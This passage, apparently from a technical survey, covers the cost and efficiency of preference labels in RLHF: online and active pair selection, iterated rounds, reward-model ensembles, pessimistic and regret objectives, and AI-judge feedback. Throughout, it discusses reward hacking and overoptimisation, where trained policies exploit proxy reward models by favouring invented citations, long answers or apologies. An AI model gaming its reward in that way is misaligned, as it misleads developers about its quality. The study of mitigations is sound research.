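Scaling also helped with both false answers and risky goals in a second family of models, Qwen3, with sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the result for risky goals depended on the smallest model. In the Qwen2.5 models, the advantage of size seemed to shrink towards the top of the range, so the exponents may overstate the benefit of scaling beyond 72 billion parameters.

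Canale's examples were not human comparisons. For sycophancy, he trained each model to give the same answer with the user's opinion in the prompt as it gave without it, which requires no human judgement. He tested the models only on questions with two possible answers. His exponents are therefore evidence that the amount of correction depends on the behaviour, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many preference labels to order for a larger model.

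Even if a larger model needs fewer labels, labelling may not cost less, because the model's answers may be harder to judge. Suppose a model ten times larger needs 70% fewer labels, but each label takes four times as long. Labelling would cost 20% more.

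## Choosing comparisons and collecting them during training

A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by collecting comparisons while the policy trains, and by using software to choose which pairs people see. In experiments, the reduction ranges from almost nothing to nine-tenths. Nearly all the recent evidence comes from simulations in which a model supplies the labels, so the reduction with real people is still uncertain.

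### Labels on the current policy's answers

In offline labelling, people compare answers from the original model, and the developer then optimises the policy against a fixed reward model. In online labelling, people compare the policy's latest answers, and the developer updates the reward model as labels arrive.

Suppose that answer quality follows a normal distribution and training has raised the policy's average by two standard deviations. The reward model must then distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. Only about five in 10,000 comparisons of the original model's answers would be between two answers above the new average, compared with about 2,500 in 10,000 comparisons of the new policy's answers. Offline labels mostly distinguish bad answers from mediocre ones, and the trained policy now gives few of either.

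In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested different sources for the answer pairs over three rounds of training. The final average reward was 0.21 when both answers came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model. The win rates were close (92.5% and 91.7%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older answers made the comparisons too easy. Easy comparisons are less informative, since a label on a pair with 95–5 odds carries only 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for an even pair.

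### What repeated rounds add

The simplest kind of online labelling repeats the whole process in rounds. The developer collects labels on the latest policy, retrains the reward model and optimises again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, it adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The total is

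R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance d into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the reward. With the invented values used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the reward from a single round peaks at 1.48. Covering the same distance in two rounds adds 1.02, a third round adds another 0.60, and a fourth adds 0.43.

The estimate assumes that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay the same. The first assumption has some support, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The second is doubtful, because it means a tenth round can improve the policy as much as the first did. It also requires every round's reward model to be as good as the first, which probably means buying a full set of new labels each time. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must fail above some number of rounds, because otherwise an unlimited number of tiny rounds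 would produce unlimited reward.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion, which supplied the labels. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

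In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round it had four times as many labels as in the first, so part of the improvement came from quantity. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first one, which means fresh labels help even when the number of labels stays the same.

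Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made its answers less varied, so further training had fewer distinct answers to select from.

This fits poorly with the βd log k formula, which describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. But the formula describes shorter rounds than those of Wolf and colleagues, who trained long enough in each round to overoptimise. A developer who stopped each round early might get closer to the predicted gain.

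### Updating after every 64 labels

In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) shortened the rounds to 64 comparisons and had software choose each pair. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated the labellers with a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Each round had five steps.

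1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model has 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, every head predicts the chance that the first answer wins.
3. Software finds the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most and sends it to the simulated labeller.
4. The 64 new labels slightly adjust the reward model's main score and then each of the heads.
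5. The reward model's scores slightly adjust the policy, using the labelled prompts and 64 others that need no labels.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating more answers is cheap compared with labelling them, so sixteen answers are affordable.

The third step looks for disagreement between heads, which is different from an even chance of winning. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The answers "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" mean the same thing, so every head should put the chance near 50%, and a label would teach the reward model nothing. For "positive" and "Neutral", some heads might say 90% and others 10%. The average is still 50%, but a label would show which heads are wrong. (Other methods use such disagreement to lower the scores of doubtful answers.)

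Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal. When the policy is trained on an answer from a pair, the signal becomes

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted chance that this answer beats the other. A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Without ε, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. The two cancel out, so training pushes probability away from one of the policy's own answers as hard as it pulls it towards the other, and some of that probability may end up on worse answers that nobody has checked. With ε, training favours the policy's own answers overall, which is probably why it is more stable.

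The method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. That would save about $180,000 at $1 per label, or about $1.8 million at $10. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the reduction, because online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training. Earlier studies of active selection had reported needing two to five times fewer labels, on a narrower range of prompts.

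### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the original model:

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^−b

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The experiment had one comparison for each of its 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times that many labels.

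The estimated saving at a million labels is also very sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold, and at 1.5 it would be about 70-fold. The curves also assume that both methods approach a 100% win rate, although Hou and colleagues saw performance level off early.

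The same simulated labeller gave the labels and judged the results, so the test cannot reveal the labeller's errors. This affects both methods, but it may inflate the online method's results more, because that method gets labels on its own latest answers and so has more chances to learn the labeller's quirks. The simulated choices also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlike human choices. The measured tenfold saving is therefore good evidence about learning one consistent judge's preferences, but weaker evidence about learning people's.

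A thousandfold saving is compatible with the slow, logarithmic returns that Aouad and colleagues found, because their bound applies when the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the rewards. Online labelling does not meet that condition, because early labels improve the policy and later comparisons start from better answers.

Win rate and reward are also on different scales. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, 99% to 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9. If the gap is similar for every prompt, the fitted curve implies that reward grows roughly in proportion to log n once the win rate is high. The projected returns are therefore logarithmic too, but with a steeper slope for the new method.

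When reward rises this slowly with more labels, matching a modest gain in reward takes a huge number of extra labels. Under the formula for pairs chosen in advance, going from a million labels to a billion raises the maximum improvement by only 21%. Researchers could therefore report that a method that raised the reward by 21% needs only a thousandth as many labels.

### When random pairs are good enough

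Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively choosing pairs over sampling them at random. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, using AI judges as labellers. Their selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Win rates were no better than with random pairs from the same policy, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

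Selection did make the weakest model more stable. When the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, training on random pairs lowered its scores on general tests by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the scores hardly changed.

The different selection rules may explain why this result differs from Google DeepMind's. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy already strongly favours one answer, so the label is often predictable. The Google DeepMind method instead selects pairs on which its heads disagree. Both studies suggest that random pairs from the current policy are a strong baseline, and that a developer should try them before anything more elaborate.

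Instead of choosing among finished answers, a developer can encourage the policy to write unfamiliar ones. DEPO, a method by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, represents each comparison by the difference between the language model's internal activations for the two answers. During training, it adds a bonus for comparisons unlike earlier ones. The bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n similar comparisons.

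After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in its training, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. In a separate test on programming problems, where the preferred answer was the one that passed more tests rather than the one a human chose, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems with DEPO and 14.5% with online DPO. These gains are small, but the online DPO baseline also used fresh labels.

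A badly designed rule for choosing comparisons can waste labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer and two bad ones. An exploration method may favour both bad answers because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one, but comparing them only with each other does not reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for an exponentially long time. Always comparing against the original model can also fail, because a poor original answer loses nearly every time. They propose pairing an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. Their guarantee covers a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

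### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another way to use fewer human labels is to have a language model label the easy pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label a whole dataset, then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.

- **Strong agreement.** The label is probably right, so they keep it.
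- **Strong disagreement.** The label is probably wrong, so they reverse it without asking anyone.
- **Weak agreement or mild disagreement.** The reward model has found no clear reason to prefer either answer. People label some of these pairs, starting next to the ones with reversed labels.

They then retrain the reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeat the process. Each human label counts four times so that the human labels still influence the model, even though the AI labels are far more numerous.

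The team tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and on the Reddit summaries. People supplied 6% of the labels for HH-RLHF and 7% for the summaries. The last two columns give the win rates of policies trained with DPO on each set of labels, against a model trained only to imitate good answers.

| Labels | Helpful and harmless answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
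| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more on hard pairs than on random ones. The comparison with all-human labels is less reliable, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels in the public datasets, reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in the first dataset and 20% in the second), and treated the result as the human labels. This may have corrected many mistakes, but it also made the labels more consistent than people's and easier for another reward model to reproduce. A developer with real labellers would probably need more than 6% or 7%.

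Hard pairs are also likely to get the least reliable labels. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two researchers labelled 204 comparisons and agreed on 69.6% of them. The comparisons an AI judge was unsure about tended to be ambiguous for the researchers too. If a pair is hard because tastes differ, a human label shows only which response that labeller prefers.

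Even so, the saving could be large. The first dataset has 161,000 pairs, which would cost $161,000 to label at $1 each. Labelling 6% of them would cost about $9,700. If each hard pair needed three people and each label cost $2, the total would be about $58,000, a little over a third of the cost of labelling every pair once at $1.

### Keeping labellers on call

Online labelling adds costs because the labellers and the computers have to wait for each other. Suppose a developer collects 20,000 labels in batches of 64, and each label takes four minutes. With 64 people always ready, the 313 batches take 21 hours to label and cost about $40,000 at $30 an hour. If the computers need another four minutes after each batch to update the models and write new answers, the labellers spend half their paid time waiting, doubling the cost of labelling. Renting 1,000 processors at $1.75 an hour each would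 also cost about $37,000 for the 21 hours they spend waiting for labels.

At these prices, online labelling is still worthwhile if it replaces 200,000 offline labels, which would cost $400,000. But if a labelling firm returned only one batch a day, the 313 batches would take most of a year. If each comparison were between two 20,000-word agent reports, which together take 160 minutes to read, the batches would take 35 days of round-the-clock work. Experts whom a developer must book weeks ahead are unlikely to be available around the clock.

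Checking the labels is harder too. A developer that buys labels in large batches can discard a bad batch before training. With updates every few minutes, a careless labeller's choices change the policy and the selection of the next pairs before anyone notices.

Larger batches reduce the waiting. Asghari and colleagues also tried retraining from scratch after every 25,600 labels, which did better than offline training but not as well as small updates. Shorter intervals improve the results but require training more models. Xu and colleagues found that spreading human labels over several batches raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but they saw no clear benefit from even smaller batches. They recommend about two batches, because each one takes extra computing and another exchange with the labellers.

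A developer can also run labelling and training at the same time, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Neither process has to wait for the other, but labellers then judge behaviour from a slightly older version of the policy.

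## Making a reward model withstand more optimisation

A developer who has spent the whole label budget can still try to make the reward model harder to exploit or to keep the policy near answers that the labels cover. These methods take computing time but no new labels. Several have raised the peak gold reward, but hardly any experiments have measured how many extra labels would have raised it as much.

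### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. Its members tend to agree about familiar kinds of answers and to differ about strange ones. A developer can average their scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores from three reward models.

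| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Cites an invented source, which fools one model | −0.5 | 4.0, 0.0, −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.77 |
| Cites an invented source, which fools all three | −0.5 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |
| Excellent but unusual | 2.0 | 3.8, 2.0, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

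When only one model scores the answer with the invented source too highly, the mean still ranks that answer above the sound one, but the two cautious rules do not. Every rule ranks the bad answer higher when all three models make the same mistake, because their scores then agree.

Taking the lowest score therefore works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. If each of five models independently overrated 10% of bad answers, all five would overrate the same bad answer only once in 100,000. But if half of each model's errors came from a shared cause, all five would overrate the same bad answer at least 5% of the time.

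In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the team reversed a quarter of the labels. They trained five proxy reward models on each dataset and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

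With best-of-n sampling, gold reward did not decline under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples, but it did decline under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. These percentages overstate the benefit to a developer who would stop at the peak, because they compare results at the largest number of samples, where a single model may already be past its peak.

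With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Also adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. Ensembles of four or five models did better than ensembles of three, but four and five usually differed little.

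### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues simulated only random label errors, so they could test an ensemble's protection against those errors but not against labellers' biases. If most labellers favour long answers, all five models will learn to give long answers higher scores. The models also started from the same pretrained model, which is another source of shared mistakes. Training each one on different labels would make their errors less alike but would also make each model less accurate, so the team trained all five on the full dataset.

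Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. They found that ensemble members often made similar errors, which a policy could exploit without causing the members to disagree.

### Keeping the policy near the labelled answers

The simplest precaution is to stop training early, but the right moment is hard to predict, partly because it can depend on the training algorithm. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained the same policy against the same reward model with two algorithms. Gold reward peaked at 27 nats with PPO and at 39 nats with GRPO, a variant that compares several answers to the same prompt.

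A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point throughout training, but Gao and colleagues found that it raised the gold reward no more than early stopping did. Wang and colleagues object that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it, so it can also block changes that would have improved the answers.

KL divergence also increases only slightly when a very rare answer becomes much more common, as the example of heavy-tailed errors showed. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats. If a policy instead stops giving the worse half of its answers, the divergence is 0.69 nats, more than eight times as large, even though the policy gives no unfamiliar answers.

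The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure:

χ² = average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y) / π_ref(y), minus 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The one-in-a-million answer produces a divergence of about 100, while dropping the worse half of answers produces a divergence of 1. The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty raises an answer's probability in proportion to its reward (above a cut-off), whereas under a KL penalty the probability rises exponentially with reward.

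A short calculation, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives a guarantee:

average error under the new policy ≤ typical error under the reference policy × √(1 + χ²)

If χ² is at most 3, the average error can be at most twice the root-mean-square error on the original answers. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee when the errors have heavy tails. But the χ² limit is very restrictive. A limit of 3 allows about best-of-7 sampling, whereas best-of-1,000 has a χ² of about 500.

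Guarantees of this kind depend on coverage. Labels cover a policy if every answer the policy often gives was also reasonably common among the answers people compared. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all answers, of the policy's probability of giving an answer to that answer's share of the labelled data. An answer that makes up 20% of the policy's output and 2% of the labelled answers has a ratio of 10.

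A pessimistic selection rule uses this ratio directly. It considers every reward function that differs from the reward model by at most ε on average over the labelled answers, and it judges each policy by the worst of them. Wang and colleagues show that the worst case equals the policy's proxy reward minus ε times its coverage ratio. They also prove that the chosen policy's true reward falls short of the best available policy's by at most

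2 × ε × (coverage ratio of the best policy)

With ε = 0.05 and a ratio of 10, the shortfall is at most 1. The labelled data only has to cover the best policy well, because the rule heavily penalises policies full of answers that are rare in that data, even if the reward model scores them highly. But the guarantee is useless if the best answers are missing from the data.

### What caution costs

When reward models disagree about an answer, its score may be too high or too low. In the table of invented scores, the excellent but unusual answer has twice the true quality of the ordinary one, and both cautious rules reject it. If five models' scores for an answer vary with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest is on average 1.16 below their mean, so when answers are ranked by their lowest score, this one must be better by about that much to beat one on which the models agree. Unfamiliar answers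 include most of the reward model's worst mistakes, but also improvements that the original policy rarely found. A developer who can still buy labels could have people compare these answers instead of avoiding them.

Pessimism can even discard correct information from the reward model. Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in these scores could add up to 2. In the worst case, the entire error falls on the answer the policy gives most often, so that its score is 2 too high. The policy that does best in the worst case therefore gives all three answers equally often, including the one that probably has no merit.

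Wang and colleagues therefore minimise regret, the difference between the policy's reward and what the best policy would have earned had the true rewards been known. Their formulas give these results for the three answers:

| Objective | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Best worst-case reward | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
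| Smallest worst-case regret | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.88 |

The regret rule still hedges, but mostly between the two answers that could plausibly be best. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret rule does at least as well as the worst-case rule, even when the gaps between the scores are wrong.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the team approximated the rule in training with a bonus. The bonus goes mainly to sampled answers that score highly on the proxy but that the policy seldom gives, and the bonus grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The team tested this on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a proxy fine-tuned on about 20,000 comparisons that the gold model labelled. The table gives averages over five runs.

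| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with the bonus added to GRPO | 1.43 | 32 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 nats |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36 nats |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 nats |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 nats |

The regret method reached a higher peak than GRPO, but at a smaller divergence, so it did not postpone the decline. Its lead also depends on settings that the team tuned with the gold model and on how the bonus is divided among answers. A simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one answer peaked at 1.17, below plain GRPO.

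The poor results for ensembles are not strong evidence against them, because the five members started from small general-purpose language models, while the single proxy started from a reward model already trained on other preference data. The comparison suggests that an ensemble of five weak reward models performs worse than one good one, but it did not test whether an ensemble of five good ones would do better still.

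### Changing how the reward model scores

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) redesign the reward model's last layer. An ordinary reward model adds up many positive and negative numbers to get a score. Their model describes each answer by 1,024 non-negative features and adds them up using non-negative weights. Training pushes most of these values towards zero and treats them as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers. The researchers assume that a few strong features will capture what people value and leave less room for accidental patterns.

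The correlation between answer length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took only about 1% longer, whereas training an ensemble of five takes five times the work.

This study gives the clearest figure for labels saved. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the new reward model trained on 1,000 labels was as accurate as an ordinary one trained on 20,000. With 40,000 labels, it beat an ordinary one with 400,000 on all four tests and with both starting models the team tried.

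The saving may be smaller than it looks. The team's listed settings give the new model five times the learning rate of the ordinary one, so the ordinary one may have learned too slowly, especially from 1,000 labels. An earlier method, InfoRM, also came within about a point of the new model on RewardBench when both had 40,000 labels. These figures are for accuracy, which was a poor guide to the trained policy's performance in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

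The evidence from optimisation is thinner. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, one ordinary reward model's choices showed overoptimisation and the new model's did not, but that test reaches only 5 nats. Duan and colleagues also trained two policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. The first policy's average rose from 67.5 to 75.0, with two-thirds of the gain coming from a single trivia test. The second rose only from 62.1 to 62.3. (The paper reports gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but its averages for the untrained policies do not match the individual scores.)

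The new design makes some of the reward model's remaining faults easier to see. One of the model's most heavily weighted features responded most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since no weight can be negative, the feature raised that refusal's score.

Huang and colleagues instead update the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting new labels. They add a small module that reads the policy's internal activations for each answer. After each round of policy training, they take several answers to the same prompt, treat the highest-scoring as better than the lowest-scoring, and train the module and the scoring layer on these pairs.

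The method assumes the reward model is right about its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If it overrates apologies, an apology may win these pairs, and the updates will strengthen the mistake. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers and a correction removes the effect of length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed throughout | 28.4% |
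| Trained further on labelled pairs, then fixed | 30.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated, without activations | 31.0% |
| Full method | 34.5% |
| Full method, with random noise instead of activations | 25.4% |

The activations carry useful information, since replacing them with noise made the policy worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. The full method also helped more than extra labelled pairs did. But the reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose training data already contained 26 million pairs, so a few more similar pairs could add little. They might have helped a less thoroughly trained reward model much more. The experiment did not measure gold reward, so it does not show whether the method raises or delays the peak.

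### What the methods are worth in labels

None of these studies measures how many extra labels would have produced the same gain in gold reward, but a rough estimate is possible for the regret method. Its peak gold reward was 13% higher than GRPO's, with a proxy fine-tuned on about 20,000 labels. If the peak grows in proportion to √log(1 + 2M), like the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived, a 13% rise would take about 340,000 labels in total. If it grows as M^0.1, which their measurements do not rule out, about 66,000 would be enough. At $1 per label, the method would save between $46,000 and $320,000. This range is itself uncertain because the proxy had already been trained on other preference data.

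A direct test would train reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and more labels, with and without the method, and compare their peak gold reward. Coste and colleagues came closest. They varied the number of labels and found that ensembles still helped as the dataset grew, but they compared final rewards instead of peaks and did not calculate how many labels an ensemble replaces.

It is also unclear whether such methods still help as the reward model improves. Ensembles added to the gains from more labels and larger reward models, but the regret method helped less with a better reward model. When Wang and colleagues replaced their proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, with one that agreed on 95.2%, most of the methods they compared gave similar results. They conclude that the regret method helps most when the reward model is informative but imperfect, because a very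 weak one limits every method and a very accurate one leaves little to correct.

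## Replacing human comparisons with model judgements, tests and rubrics

Developers can now do much of a language model's training without asking people to compare two answers. Another language model can make the comparison, a program can test whether an answer is correct, or a model can grade an answer against a written list of requirements, called a rubric. If these substitutes work well enough, developers can stop buying human labels, so the slow returns on those labels hardly matter.

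There is a good case that model judgements, tests and rubrics ease the limit that human labels place on progress. The argument for that limit depends on human time, which does not get cheaper as computing does, and all three substitutes replace most of that time with computing. A language model's comparison costs about a hundredth of a person's, and in some experiments people liked the policies trained on model comparisons just as much as those trained on human ones. A program can check a million solutions, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects its results. Developers already rely on such checks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes developers as increasingly using reinforcement learning for complex tasks in areas like software development. Rubrics extend the approach to fields such as medicine, where no program can check the answer.

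### Labels from a language model

AI feedback was first used on a large scale for harmlessness. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model reads a prompt, two answers and one of 16 principles, and judges which answer fits the principle better. The model produced about 183,000 harmlessness labels this way, while people still provided 135,000 labels on helpfulness.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google team then compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one summarisation policy on human labels and another on labels from a language model. People then compared each policy's summaries with those of a model trained only on example summaries. They preferred the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 71% of the time. When people compared the two policies with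 each other, they preferred each about half the time.

Later results vary more by task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained only on GPT-4o's labels did about one point worse than policies trained on human labels for Reddit summaries, but more than six points worse for helpful and harmless answers. AI labels seem to be a closer substitute for human labels on a narrow task, where most people agree on what makes a good answer.

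At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a million comparisons would cost $10,000 to $20,000 from a model and $1.3 million from people. The gap widens for long documents. Two 20,000-word agent reports come to about 53,000 tokens, which would cost 16 cents for a model to read at $3 per million tokens and $80 for a person to read at $30 an hour. Neither price includes checking whether the reports are true.

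Leading developers describe AI feedback as an ordinary part of training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, used no human-written answers and used a judge model with access to the rules. Neither company has published the share of its preference labels that still comes from people.

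Developers have moved away from human comparisons quickly. Shortly after Meta released Llama 3.1, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that models had begun to replace people in writing example answers, but that developers still needed human preferences. He quoted Thomas Scialom, a post-training lead, who would have spent his whole data budget on preferences. Lambert also warned that buyers could no longer be sure that labelling firms produced their data without using language models. Some developers may therefore have paid the price of human labels for labels generated by AI.

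### What people still supply

People write the principles an AI judge follows, which takes little time but determines much of how it chooses. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to know whether helpfulness or truthfulness came first, and someone has to make the same decision for an AI judge. People also supply seed labels, which teach a judge their preferences or test whether an existing judge's choices already match those preferences. Finally, they check the judge's choices.

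A developer can check a judge by having people label a sample of the pairs it has labelled. A sample of 1,000 pairs would cost $1,300 at Banerjee and colleagues' price, and if the judge agreed with people on 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. The cost is the same whether the judge labels ten thousand pairs or ten million, which is the best argument for AI feedback on a tight budget. But an error that affects one pair in a thousand would appear only about once in the sample. Optimisation can make a rare kind of answer common, so the developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes.

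A model judge's errors matter more than a single human labeller's because the judge repeats them consistently. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that AI feedback replaces a compressed version of human values with a compressed version of another model's idea of those values. The policy can then learn to exploit that model's blind spots and language habits.

Suppose a model judge gets 5% of pairs wrong, always because it treats invented citations as real. A million labels would contain 50,000 wrong ones, all training the reward model to favour invented citations. Another million labels would cost about $15,000 and contain another 50,000 of these errors. Human labellers would not all make this mistake, because some would look the citations up.

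A model judge's consistency can also exaggerate a mild preference. If people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of 0.4. A judge with the same preference but less variation might choose the longer answer 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.9. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training on the human labels would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 1.5, while training on the judge's labels would multiply them by 19. Mixing several judges, as Dubois and colleagues did, restores some of the variation but does less to correct errors that the judges share.

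### Judges that reason before they answer

Letting a judge reason before it decides might fix its errors. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text instead of giving a score, so it can work through the two answers before choosing. Raychev and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether this improves training.

Their experiment used human judgement only at the start.

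1. They took 21,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as preferred. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs became the gold judge.
2. The gold judge relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories.
3. On those labels, the team trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of them learned to give a verdict directly. The others learned to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct verdict.
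4. Each small judge then trained a story-writing policy by online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first story would cancel out.

In a 460-step run, the judge compares about 88,000 pairs. At $1 each, human comparisons would have cost $88,000 per run and $1.4 million for the 16 main runs, so hardly any university group could have afforded the experiment with human judges.

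Much of the reasoning judges' accuracy on a fixed set of stories came from training. An untrained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first was right 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

They were more accurate than the direct judges but usually trained worse policies. The table shows how much higher the policy's best gold rating was with the direct judge. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

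| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
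| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The interval excludes zero in five of the eight settings, but the intervals reflect only the particular comparisons between stories. The team ran each setting once, and training the same policy again might give a different result.

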